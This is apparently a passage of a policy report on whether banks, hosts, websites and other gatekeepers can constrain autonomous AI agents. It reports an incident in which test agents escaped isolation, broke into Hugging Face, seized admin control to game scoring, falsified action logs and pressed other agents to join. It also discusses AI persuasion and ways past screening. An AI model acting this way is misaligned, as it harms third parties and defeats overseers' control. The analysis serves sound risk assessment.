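Agents don't have to sign their requests, and almost all human visitors send unsigned requests too. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is automated, human or evading anything. A website that wants to stop unsigned agents still has to rely on bot detection.

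Cloudflare's default gives some operators a reason not to sign. Suppose bot detection catches 60% of unsigned agents on a page with advertisements. An unsigned agent then gets in 40% of the time, while one that identifies itself is always blocked. Perplexity similarly declined to identify its Assistant to Amazon. Lee and Becker want agents that identify themselves to get more access, but that requires site owners to admit at least some of them.

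Where sites admit agents that sign their requests, the remaining unsigned agents become harder to pick out. Suppose a shop has 10,000 human visitors and 1,000 agents a day, and its bot detection catches 90% of unsigned agents and wrongly flags 2% of people. If none of the agents sign, it flags 900 agents and 200 people. If 900 of the agents start to sign and the shop lets them in, it flags 90 agents and the same 200 people, so most of the visitors it flags are human.

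| | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged visitors who are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents sign | 900 | 200 | 82% |
| 900 agents sign | 90 | 200 | 31% |

The shop benefits from no longer blocking agents it would have welcomed, but its detector still turns away 200 people a day and now stops only 90 agents. The shop may decide to loosen the detector, even though the agents left in the unsigned group are more likely to be hiding. The 90% catch rate is probably too high for those agents, since some of their operators will have designed them to resemble people.

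A shop could instead require every visitor to present a credential. This would restrict unsigned agents much more, but it would also end anonymous browsing for everyone else. Lee and Becker acknowledge that their system might not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable", and say that small sources of traffic need privacy. Most shops would probably rather tolerate some hidden agents than ask every customer for identification.

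To test whether a site's credential rules limit a particular agent, a tester can send the agent once with its credential and once without. If it completes the same purchase both times, the rules have not constrained it. The tester should try the agent without its credential both in a new browser and in one its owner has used for years, because the site may admit an agent with a familiar browsing history even if it would block the same agent for presenting its credential.

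## When one permissive counterparty is enough

A bank's refusal limits an agent only if the agent cannot find another that will accept it. According to the weakest-link argument, an agent's access depends on the most permissive supplier it can reach, however strict the others are. The experience of counterfeit sellers and of criminals who need web servers suggests, over many years, that this argument holds much more for some services than for others.

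### The odds that someone accepts

Suppose an agent applies to *n* banks, and each independently accepts it with probability *p*. The chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 2% and the agent applies to 100 banks, the chance is about 87%. These numbers and those in the table, which also sets *p* at 2%, are illustrative. Nobody has measured *p* for AI agents.

| Illustrative case | Chance that the agent gets all it needs |
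|---|---|
| One service, 100 suppliers that decide independently | 87% |
| One service, 100 suppliers that leave the decision to five screening companies | 10% |
| One service, 100 suppliers with identical screening | 2% |
| Three services, each with 100 independent suppliers | 65% |
| Three services, one of which has only 10 suppliers | 14% |

The number of suppliers matters much less if they screen in the same way. If 100 banks use the same software with the same settings, an agent that fails screening at one will probably fail at the rest. An assessor should also look for the service with the fewest independent suppliers, because it matters more than the others.

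Even if every supplier becomes somewhat stricter, an agent that tries many of them can still have a substantial chance of being accepted. If each of 100 banks independently has a 0.5% chance of accepting the agent, the chance that at least one does is 39%. To bring that below 10%, each bank's chance of accepting it has to fall to about 0.1%.

The formula assumes that the agent doesn't know which banks are permissive. If somebody has published the name of one, a single application may be enough. The formula also ignores what happens after acceptance. An account with a 30% chance of closing each month lasts 3.3 months on average. If closures are independent, an agent that needs three such accounts at once would lose the first after about 1.5 months on average.

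### Companies and accounts without an identity check

The closest real measurement of *p* comes from the sale of shell companies, which can hold assets and bank accounts but have no substantial business of their own. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes two rounds of a global experiment in which researchers posed as consultants and emailed firms that set up companies for other people. The emails asked what a company would cost and what identity documents were required. International standards require these firms to establish who really owns the companies they set up.

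In the first round, in 2010 and 2011, 8.7% of 7,146 approaches produced an offer to form a company without any identification. In the second round, about ten years later, 10% of about 5,400 approaches did. At that rate, a buyer would need ten approaches on average to get an offer. The formula gives a 65% chance of at least one offer after ten approaches and a 90% chance after 22, which is a trivial number of emails for an agent to send.

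Countries had tightened their ownership rules between the two rounds, but results did not visibly improve. The researchers are cautious about the comparison because the pool of firms had changed. The UK's new public register of owners did not verify companies' declarations at the time, and it listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, as an owner.

In the first round, a buyer needed more than 25 approaches to get an offer of an untraceable company in offshore centres, but only about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. In the US, 78% of approaches got no reply, but more than 40% of the replies offered such a company. A buyer who knew which firms answered foreign customers would therefore need far fewer approaches than average.

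A customer who receives an emailed offer to set up a company must still complete the incorporation and open a bank account. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and asked banks around the world for accounts. *Behavioural Institutionalism*, a draft of the study, reports that only 22.7% of 15,563 requests to about 5,000 banks received a reply. Most of the non-replies probably had little to do with screening, since about 75% of banks had also ignored an earlier, harmless enquiry.

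The banks that replied treated risky and safe customers much the same. They refused more often when a customer demanded secrecy or had a link to Pakistan, which the researchers used to signal a risk of terrorist financing. But whether a company stated a turnover of $500,000 or $30 million made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that banks mostly follow standard scripts. If so, an agent would gain little by asking the same bank twice, but another bank might have a different script.

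ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that about a third of the replies asking for identification did not specify that it had to be the owner's, so a representative's passport might have been enough. But these were replies to enquiries, and a bank could still have asked for the owner's documents later.

### Three banks behind most spam sales

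Criminals, like AI agents, need several services at once, and some are much scarcer than others. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010. They followed these to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software, and recorded which companies provided each shop's domain name and web servers. They also bought goods from the shops and, for 76 purchases, identified the acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on the seller's behalf.

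| What the shops needed | Concentration in 2010 | Alternatives | Replacing a lost supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web hosting | The largest host had just over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of hosts, millions of hijacked computers | On demand, from about $30 a month |
| Domain names | One registrar had almost 40% | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 for a new name |
| Card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the goods advertised | Few banks willing to take such customers | Days or weeks, with high fees |

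The 76 purchases went through only 13 banks. Thousands of banks could have accepted card payments, so the total number of banks was a poor guide to how many were available to the sellers. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for four months after the study. Several sellers changed banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared.

The 95% figure is an estimate weighted by spam volume. The researchers could not buy from every site, so they assumed that all the shops in one sales network used the same bank, and their repeat purchases largely supported this assumption. They also studied only three kinds of goods. Still, the difference between payments and hosting is too large for these limits to explain.

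### When the payment accounts closed

That study suggested that pressure on banks would hurt the sellers more than pressure on hosts, but did not test it. Trademark owners soon tested it by complaining to card networks about particular payment accounts. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales networks for two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. The researchers attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 of the trademark owners' complaints.

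In all but a few cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then compared their next purchase from the same seller with purchases made after other accounts had stopped working.

| The next purchase | Account ended without a recorded complaint (185) | Account ended after a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
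| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly pushed sellers out of their banks but did much less to push them out of business, since the final row hardly differs between the two groups. The pattern also differed by product, which the combined figure does not show. Of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, 6 (38%) had no working successor, compared with 18% of those without complaints. For medicines, the figure was 13% with complaints and 18% without. These numbers are small, and trademark owners did not choose their targets at random.

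The software sellers provide the best evidence of success. Microsoft's complaints began in November 2011 (Savage 2013). That month, one sales network told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, someone on an underground forum wrote that all such networks had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the software company's persistence in pursuing every new account the sellers opened. A bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble within weeks.

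Switching banks was expensive even for the sellers that managed it. Banks commonly withhold 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller that loses its bank can also lose the withheld money, in many cases more than $1 million.

Two of the surviving software sellers kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, because only a trademark's owner could complain about it. Other sellers began to screen their customers for investigators. One medicine seller asked new buyers for photo identification, and an advertiser said that only about 10% of its orders then went through. By 2012 most medicine sales carried a false description of the business, which put the accounts at greater risk if the card network noticed.

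In later research, McCoy (2016) described rogue payment companies that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. According to APWG, which runs a conference on cybercrime, researchers who made further test purchases found that sellers quickly took evasive action. NMI, a payments company, cites a finding by the security firm Recorded Future that scam merchant accounts increased fourfold in a year, across 230 payment processors in 40 countries. This is a reason not to assume that the three-bank bottleneck still exists, but it does not prove that the bottleneck has gone, because it counts detected accounts rather than the money that passed through them.

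The lesson applies best to an agent that sells to the public. Such an agent needs an acquiring bank, which anybody can identify by placing a test order. Investigators can't place a test order with an agent that only buys servers and data. That agent may also be able to use payment methods that failed the spam sellers. Some of those sellers tried Bitcoin unsuccessfully after losing their banks. Their customers were ordinary shoppers who expected to pay by card. An agent that already holds tokens only needs a supplier that accepts them.

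### Hosts that ignore complaints

Hosting has proved much harder to close off. Bulletproof hosts rent servers to criminals and promise to ignore complaints and police requests. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed the internal databases of one such host, MaxiDed, after the authorities shut it down and seized its servers. MaxiDed got its servers from many legitimate hosting companies, so few of them could have stopped it by refusing to supply it. But its profit margins were thin, so a modest rise in costs might have made it unsustainable.

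The more recent case of Virtualine shows how long such a host can last. In 2025 it boasted on a forum that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists". Authorities in three countries complained to it in January 2026 about a forum that it allegedly served, but the FBI did not seize its main domain until October. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the company had received almost one-fifth of all the illicit inflow that researchers tracked in the year to date. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that it operated under at least five other names.

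Taking a host's domain closes its shopfront. It does not by itself disconnect the servers its customers have already rented.

Closing hosts also makes room for others. *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), by the security company Intel 471, describes a market in which newcomers have replaced the declining old leaders. The *n* in the formula may therefore have gone up. More small hosts mean more separate decisions about whom to serve, though a small host may also be less reliable.

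An agent that gets a server from a tolerant host could still depend on a stricter company for its model, unless it found suitable chips on a permissionless market.

### Pressure on permissive suppliers

A permissive supplier usually needs suppliers of its own, and they can refuse it in turn.

| Permissive party | Who can put pressure on it | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| A seller's acquiring bank | The card network | Money in fines, and eventually the right to handle cards |
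| A small bank abroad | A larger bank that moves dollars for it | The ability to send and receive dollars |
| A tolerant host | The networks that connect it to the internet | Its connection |
| Any of these | A government that imposes sanctions | Assets and most dealings with companies in that country |

The card networks' process is the most developed. According to Krebs on Security (2012), a network that receives a complaint warns the seller's bank. The bank investigates, and unless it contests the complaint, it must prevent further sales of that kind or face escalating fines. In 2011 Visa began requiring banks to have $100 million in equity capital if they signed new contracts with high-risk online sellers, which reduced the number of banks that could take them.

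Publicity can also work. The three-bank study named Azerigazbank as the largest processor of spam sales, and sellers of medicines used it far less afterwards. Levchenko and colleagues proposed a stronger measure, that American card issuers decline certain payments to the banks the researchers had identified. Investigators could update a list of these banks faster than a seller could find a new one. American card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way.

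Network operators can act even faster. In November 2008, the internet providers of McColo, a web host in California, cut it off, and worldwide spam volume fell by more than half almost immediately. It recovered within months as the spammers moved elsewhere.

Governments use sanctions and criminal charges against suppliers that none of these companies has dealt with. In May 2026, European police took down the infrastructure of 1VPNS, a service that helped ransomware groups hide their location. The US Treasury followed in July with sanctions that freeze its American assets and prohibit dealings with it (SC Media, *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs*, 2026). A grand jury in Ohio indicted three Russians and their hosting services over attacks that caused more than $62 million in losses (Law360, *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*).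 Payment companies face similar risks. In 2016 the US put PacNet, a large Canadian payment processor, on its sanctions list for handling the money of alleged mail fraudsters (Hirsch, *High-Risk Merchant Processing Just Got Riskier*, 2017). The Federal Trade Commission has also taken action against processors that facilitated fraud (Smith, *The Federal Trade Commission’s Enforcement of Operation Chokepoint-Related Businesses*, 2018).

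### Where the pressure fails

All of this pressure depends on somebody noticing harm. Card networks fine banks over illegal sales, and police pursue hosts that serve criminals, but there is no comparable penalty for serving a business run by software. An unattached agent that pays its bills and attacks nobody may never prompt a complaint. Pressure on suppliers is therefore better suited to stopping a harmful agent after it has acted than to stopping agents in general.

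A complaint, like the prosecution of human intermediaries, may come too late. Thirty days from complaint to closure is quick for these cases, and an agent that needs a server only for a weekend could finish before anyone complained.

The pressure weakens further across borders. An American court can take little from a host that earns cryptocurrency from customers abroad and operates in a country that will not extradite its owners. Stablecoin issuers can freeze some of the host's money, but it can ask for bitcoin instead. Levchenko and colleagues noted that selling imitation goods might not even be illegal in the countries where some of the banks were based.

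Authorities may also become less willing to punish banks. Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining?* finds that formal enforcement actions by the US Federal Reserve have fallen by nearly 50% since the Covid pandemic. A bank that fears fines less has less reason to turn away a profitable customer, although fewer penalties don't necessarily mean worse behaviour, since supervisors also correct banks in private.

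An assessor can test a claim that nobody would serve a particular agent by asking who would find out if a supplier did, and what that supplier would lose. The claim is fairly strong if a card network would find out and the supplier would lose the right to process payments, but weak if the supplier accepts cryptocurrency and has already ignored complaints for a year.

### Lawful customers who are cut off

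Shared screening also makes it hard for an honest customer who is wrongly refused by one bank to get accepted by another. Suppose, for illustration, that each bank wrongly refuses 2% of honest applicants. If three banks decide independently, all three will refuse about 8 honest applicants in a million. If they use the same screening, all three will refuse about 20,000 in a million.

The US government put Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, on its sanctions list in 2025. She then lost her Amazon account, her credit card and her Microsoft-hosted email, according to *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions to silence its critics* (Whittaker, 2026). None of those companies had to decide for itself that she was dangerous. The list worked so well against her because she uses only one name. An agent that could obtain accounts under a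 new name would be much harder to list.

Officials can also use this kind of pressure on businesses that are lawful but unpopular. Between 2013 and 2017, the US Department of Justice ran Operation Choke Point, which tried to stop fraudsters through their banks. Anthony (2025), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that it also reached payday lenders, whose loans were controversial but not illegal. The institute generally opposes such regulation, but the risk he describes would exist under any government that can ask banks to drop a category of customer. A rule against "unattended agents" could likewise cover both a runaway program and an agent running a small shop while its owner is on holiday.

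Banks are often stricter than the rules require because wrongly keeping a customer may bring a large penalty, while wrongly dropping one usually loses them only a small account. ITR Foundation's *The Cost of an Unforgiving Compliance System* makes this argument and adds that confidentiality rules on suspicious activity reports prevent banks from explaining their decisions. Customers who don't know why they were refused can do little to fix the problem.

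People disagree about why banks close accounts, even when they agree that the accounts were closed. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to investigate whether banks had dropped customers because of their conservative politics or Christian faith. American Banker's *Cato report says administration misdiagnosed debanking* reports that Anthony found little evidence that large banks had done this.

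Charities and poor countries have been among those harmed most. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, describes how HSBC closed the account of the Cordoba Foundation, a think tank that received British government money for work to prevent terrorism. The bank said only that the customer fell outside its "risk appetite". Morse (2019), a study of how financial rules affect trade, reports that large banks have also ended thousands of relationships with banks elsewhere. Tighter rules had made low-profit customers in developing countries more expensive to serve. An importer there can lose access to foreign payments because of its location, even if it has done nothing wrong.

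Wrongly excluding customers can weaken control as well as harm them. The Center for Global Development notes that regulators find transactions harder to track when money-transfer companies can no longer send funds electronically. Honest customers refused by every mainstream supplier also have a reason to try permissive ones. If they do, they give those suppliers lawful income and make their worst customers less conspicuous. An assessment of a shared blocklist should therefore cover how a customer can challenge an entry, who reviews the challenge, and how long the other suppliers keep refusing the customer during the review.

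## Routes that need no counterparty's consent

An agent that cannot open an account, pass a company's checks or hire a helper may still gain influence by routes that need no company's consent and are largely invisible to banks and marketplaces. Its own organisation may already have given it access, or it may break into computers. It may also persuade somebody who holds power, or a government may use it.

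### Access an organisation has already given

If a software company lets an agent edit its code and run programs on its servers, the agent can use the company's data, computing power and internal passwords without dealing with an outside seller. The cloud provider sees an established customer whose bill is somewhat higher than last month. Only the company can restrict the agent, by limiting its permissions, having staff review its changes or monitoring what it does.

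AI developers have gone furthest in this direction. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) describes an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. They reported using its Claude model in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, but most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Anthropic's records also showed that the longest run of actions Claude took between human inputs in an average session rose from about 10 to about 21 in six months.

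Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures are best treated as a minimum. They also rely partly on people's impressions, which can be badly wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that 16 developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%.

The share of work an agent does is also a poor measure of its access. An agent that writes 90% of a company's code may be unable to deploy any of it, while one that writes very little may hold an administrator's password. An assessor needs a list of what each agent can change without a person's approval, and some evidence that the people who approve the rest still read what they approve. A reviewer who accepts 50 changes an hour is checking little more than the man who approved his shop's payments without looking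 at them.

Agents can also extend the access they were given. OpenAI had let agents in training and testing install software packages through an internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to be isolated began leaving each other messages on this service in May 2026 and used it to reach the internet. They gained administrator control of it on June 26, and by July 4 they had used it so heavily that it stopped working.

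One of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded to the July outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. OpenAI had full power to stop its agents at that point, but these leaders lacked the information they needed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

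The best-documented case of agents taking access that nobody had offered them occurred while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In the test, an agent tries to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

The research group METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. One agent set up a message board on July 8, and about 1,200 agents found it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

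| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | An agent with an impossible task starts the message board |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet |
| 11 | Agents start running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | Many agents' runs end, including those of all the main coordinators |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' remaining access |
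| 19 | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

The agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they thought the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained the codes in the intended way. They hoped data at Hugging Face would help them fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help the others.

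According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity. In a separate summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

Some gatekeepers may have slowed the agents down. The agents tried to open accounts at Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the investigators it had not seen them succeed. They did not need new accounts, because the exposed credentials belonged to users Hugging Face had already accepted. The agents also took over a program that someone else was running on a machine rented from Modal, a cloud company. Modal had already approved the customer who rented the machine, so the agents did not need its approval.

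The attack faded before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. A large share of the agents stopped together around the start of July 12, for reasons investigators could not establish, and the rest were finding little that helped with the scoring. Hugging Face's staff and software detected and stopped the activity on its systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Other agents continued inside OpenAI and gained administrator control of a research cluster before the company intervened on July 19. OpenAI then locked away the research model's weights and delayed some of its training.

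The agents therefore took access without consent but gained no lasting control. They never had to support themselves, since OpenAI paid for the computers that ran them, and each agent stopped when its run ended. An agent trying to survive on stolen machines would have to keep finding new ones as the owners noticed. The thieves who robbed Binance had a similar problem, because stealing the cryptocurrency was much quicker than using it. The agents at Hugging Face were not trying to survive, so their failure to keep the servers is weak evidence about agents that would try.

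The investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the period they examined and could remove confidential information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The software they used to search for tampering ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained a false record of some action, because agents had learned to make it look as if they had run a different command. The examples the researchers found were small tests, but more elaborate falsification would have been harder to detect.

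METR has recorded dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped isolation to cheat on tasks. These agents were mostly trying to do well on assigned tasks. An agent working for a criminal, or one that wanted money, might choose more valuable targets and have more reason to hide its actions.

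### Persuading people who hold power

An agent that persuades the right person can use that person's authority. A finance director can approve a transfer, and a minister can sign an order. The bank may check the director's identity and find nothing wrong, because a real customer wants the payment to go through. Unlike a paid helper, the director may not realise they are acting for an agent.

Large experiments show that conversation with an AI model can change people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. Under the conditions designed to be most persuasive, people who talked to a model ended up about 16 points closer to its position than people who did not.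 Among participants who initially disagreed, the difference was about 26 points.

These are averages, so a 16-point shift does not mean that 16% of people changed sides. The effect also fades. In the part of the study that followed people up, 36% to 42% of the original shift remained after a month, so a 10-point change would have shrunk to about 4 points. This fading matters much less to an agent that needs a signature the same day than to one that needs lasting support.

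Training and instructions affected persuasiveness more than tailoring the argument to the individual did. The models persuaded mostly by making many factual claims, and settings that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Almost a third of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-up, so someone with time to check them would have a good defence.

Effects on voting are smaller where people already have firm views. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for a candidate before the 2024 US presidential election. A model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters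 by about 10 points.

Few experiments give people a reason to resist persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), however, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while a partner tried to influence them. Participants followed a Claude model's suggestion 67.5% of the time and a human's 59.9% of the time, although the humans could also earn a bonus for persuading. Being misled cost participants only a little money. This is some evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better than people at persuading those who have a reason to resist, but it doesn't settle what happens when someone could lose their job or their savings.

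None of these experiments tested a minister, a general or a bank's chief executive. Such people have advisers, rivals and formal procedures, and they can end a conversation whenever they like, whereas the participants were paid to take part. But an official who consults the same assistant every day spends far more time with it than any participant did. Nobody has measured the effect of a year of advice, so the claim that an agent could gradually take over an official's judgement is untested.

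Organisations already have a defence that does not depend on any one person's ability to resist persuasion. If two people must approve a large payment independently, an agent has to persuade both. An agent with a 20% chance of persuading each person has a 4% chance of persuading both, provided that the second doesn't simply trust the first. This rises back towards 20% if they ask the same assistant for advice.

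Agents may also have to persuade other agents. At OpenAI, one agent sent out about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Others recruited agents with little budget left and pressed them to join experiments that would probably ruin their own results. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A company that replaces its second approver with an agent could therefore lose some of the protection it expects from having two approvers.

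### Governments and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

A government can give an agent classified data, surveillance systems or a role in military operations without a bank's approval. But it usually needs a company to supply the model, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested what conditions such a company can insist on.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for these agencies allowed many activities that its ordinary terms forbid, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

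A bank can decline a payment that breaks a rule, but Anthropic could only refuse to agree to new terms or to supply further models. Models can also decline requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic treated this as a fault and worked with the agency to fix it.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". At a meeting on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. He said the government might instead obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national security requires. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President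 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

Each side has a reasonable point about who should decide. Hegseth objected to a supplier holding a veto over the military, and voters cannot remove a company's directors. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, but said that the law had not kept up with the surveillance AI makes possible and that its model was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about when a product will fail.

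The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the results so far conflict.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A defence procurement statute, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
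| Main reasoning | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process | The Pentagon had ample support for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access the model after delivering it. She ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its views. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was expected. MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit had already put an earlier government appeal on hold in April while the other case went ahead.

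The D.C. Circuit's ruling covers use of Claude in the Pentagon's information systems by the department or its contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that this gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Samuel Morse thinks the full court will probably take it up, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

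For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and supply chain, but it cannot enforce the wider ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times as much. A supplier facing a loss that large may accept government terms it would otherwise reject.

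The refusal did not keep AI out of the armed forces. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A government needs only one capable supplier that accepts its terms, just as an AI agent needs only one permissive bank. If every supplier refused, the government could still try to compel one or run a downloadable model itself.

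This evidence concerns what people in government want to do with a model, and nobody in the dispute alleged that Claude had sought influence of its own. It is relevant to agents because a state can remove most of the commercial obstacles they face. For example, an agent that runs on military computers under a general's authority does not need a bank account.

### Security teams, employers, courts and voters

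Someone who believes that agents depend on consent could reply that each of these routes has gatekeepers too. Hugging Face's security staff removed the agents. An employer can withdraw an agent's permissions, a court can stop a ministry, and voters can replace a government. On this view, the original claim holds if "gatekeeper" includes everyone who can stop an agent.

The reply is right that companies are not the only ones who can say no, but a bank's refusal works differently from a security team's. A bank can stop an applicant by doing nothing, because the applicant has no account until the bank agrees, whereas an intruder carries on until somebody notices and acts.

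| Who might stop the agent | Does the agent need their agreement first? | How quickly they acted |
|---|---|---|
| A bank with a new applicant | Yes | The account stays closed until the bank approves it |
| An employer | Yes, but often only once | OpenAI took more than seven weeks from the first signs to a full response |
| The target's security team | No | Hugging Face ended the intrusion two days after agents began running commands on its servers |
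| A court | No | A judge suspended some measures against Anthropic within a month, and ruled on them after six |
| Voters | No | At the next election |

Passwords and permissions complicate this distinction because, like a bank, they block everyone by default. The agents at Hugging Face got past them without persuading anyone to let them in. Such controls still keep many intruders out, but it is odd to say that an agent that bypasses them depended on the owner's consent.

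Counting everyone who could intervene as a gatekeeper also makes the claim much harder to test. Its defenders can say that a gatekeeper worked if someone stops an agent and failed if no one does, so the claim fits any outcome and doesn't help predict what an agent can do. It is more useful to count only people whose agreement the agent needs in advance. By that standard, the claim fails for intrusion. It holds for internal access until the employer grants that access, and for persuasion only until the person is convinced.

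Courts and legislatures also have difficulty restraining governments. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it heard the case, partly because it did not want to manage military technology during an active conflict. Judges may so be most reluctant to intervene when armed forces are using AI most heavily. Congress can change the rules for future disputes. As of July, the next defence appropriation bill would stop the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Voters can react only to what they find out about, which excludes most classified work.

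Even an organisation that wants an agent gone may need a long time to remove it. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, and in September it still expected to need until October for its classified work. It had the authority, the motive and other suppliers. A company whose agents write most of its software could find removal harder, particularly if none of its staff still understand the code. An employer that claims it could always switch its agents off can test this by switching one off for a day without warning and seeing which work stops and who can take it over.
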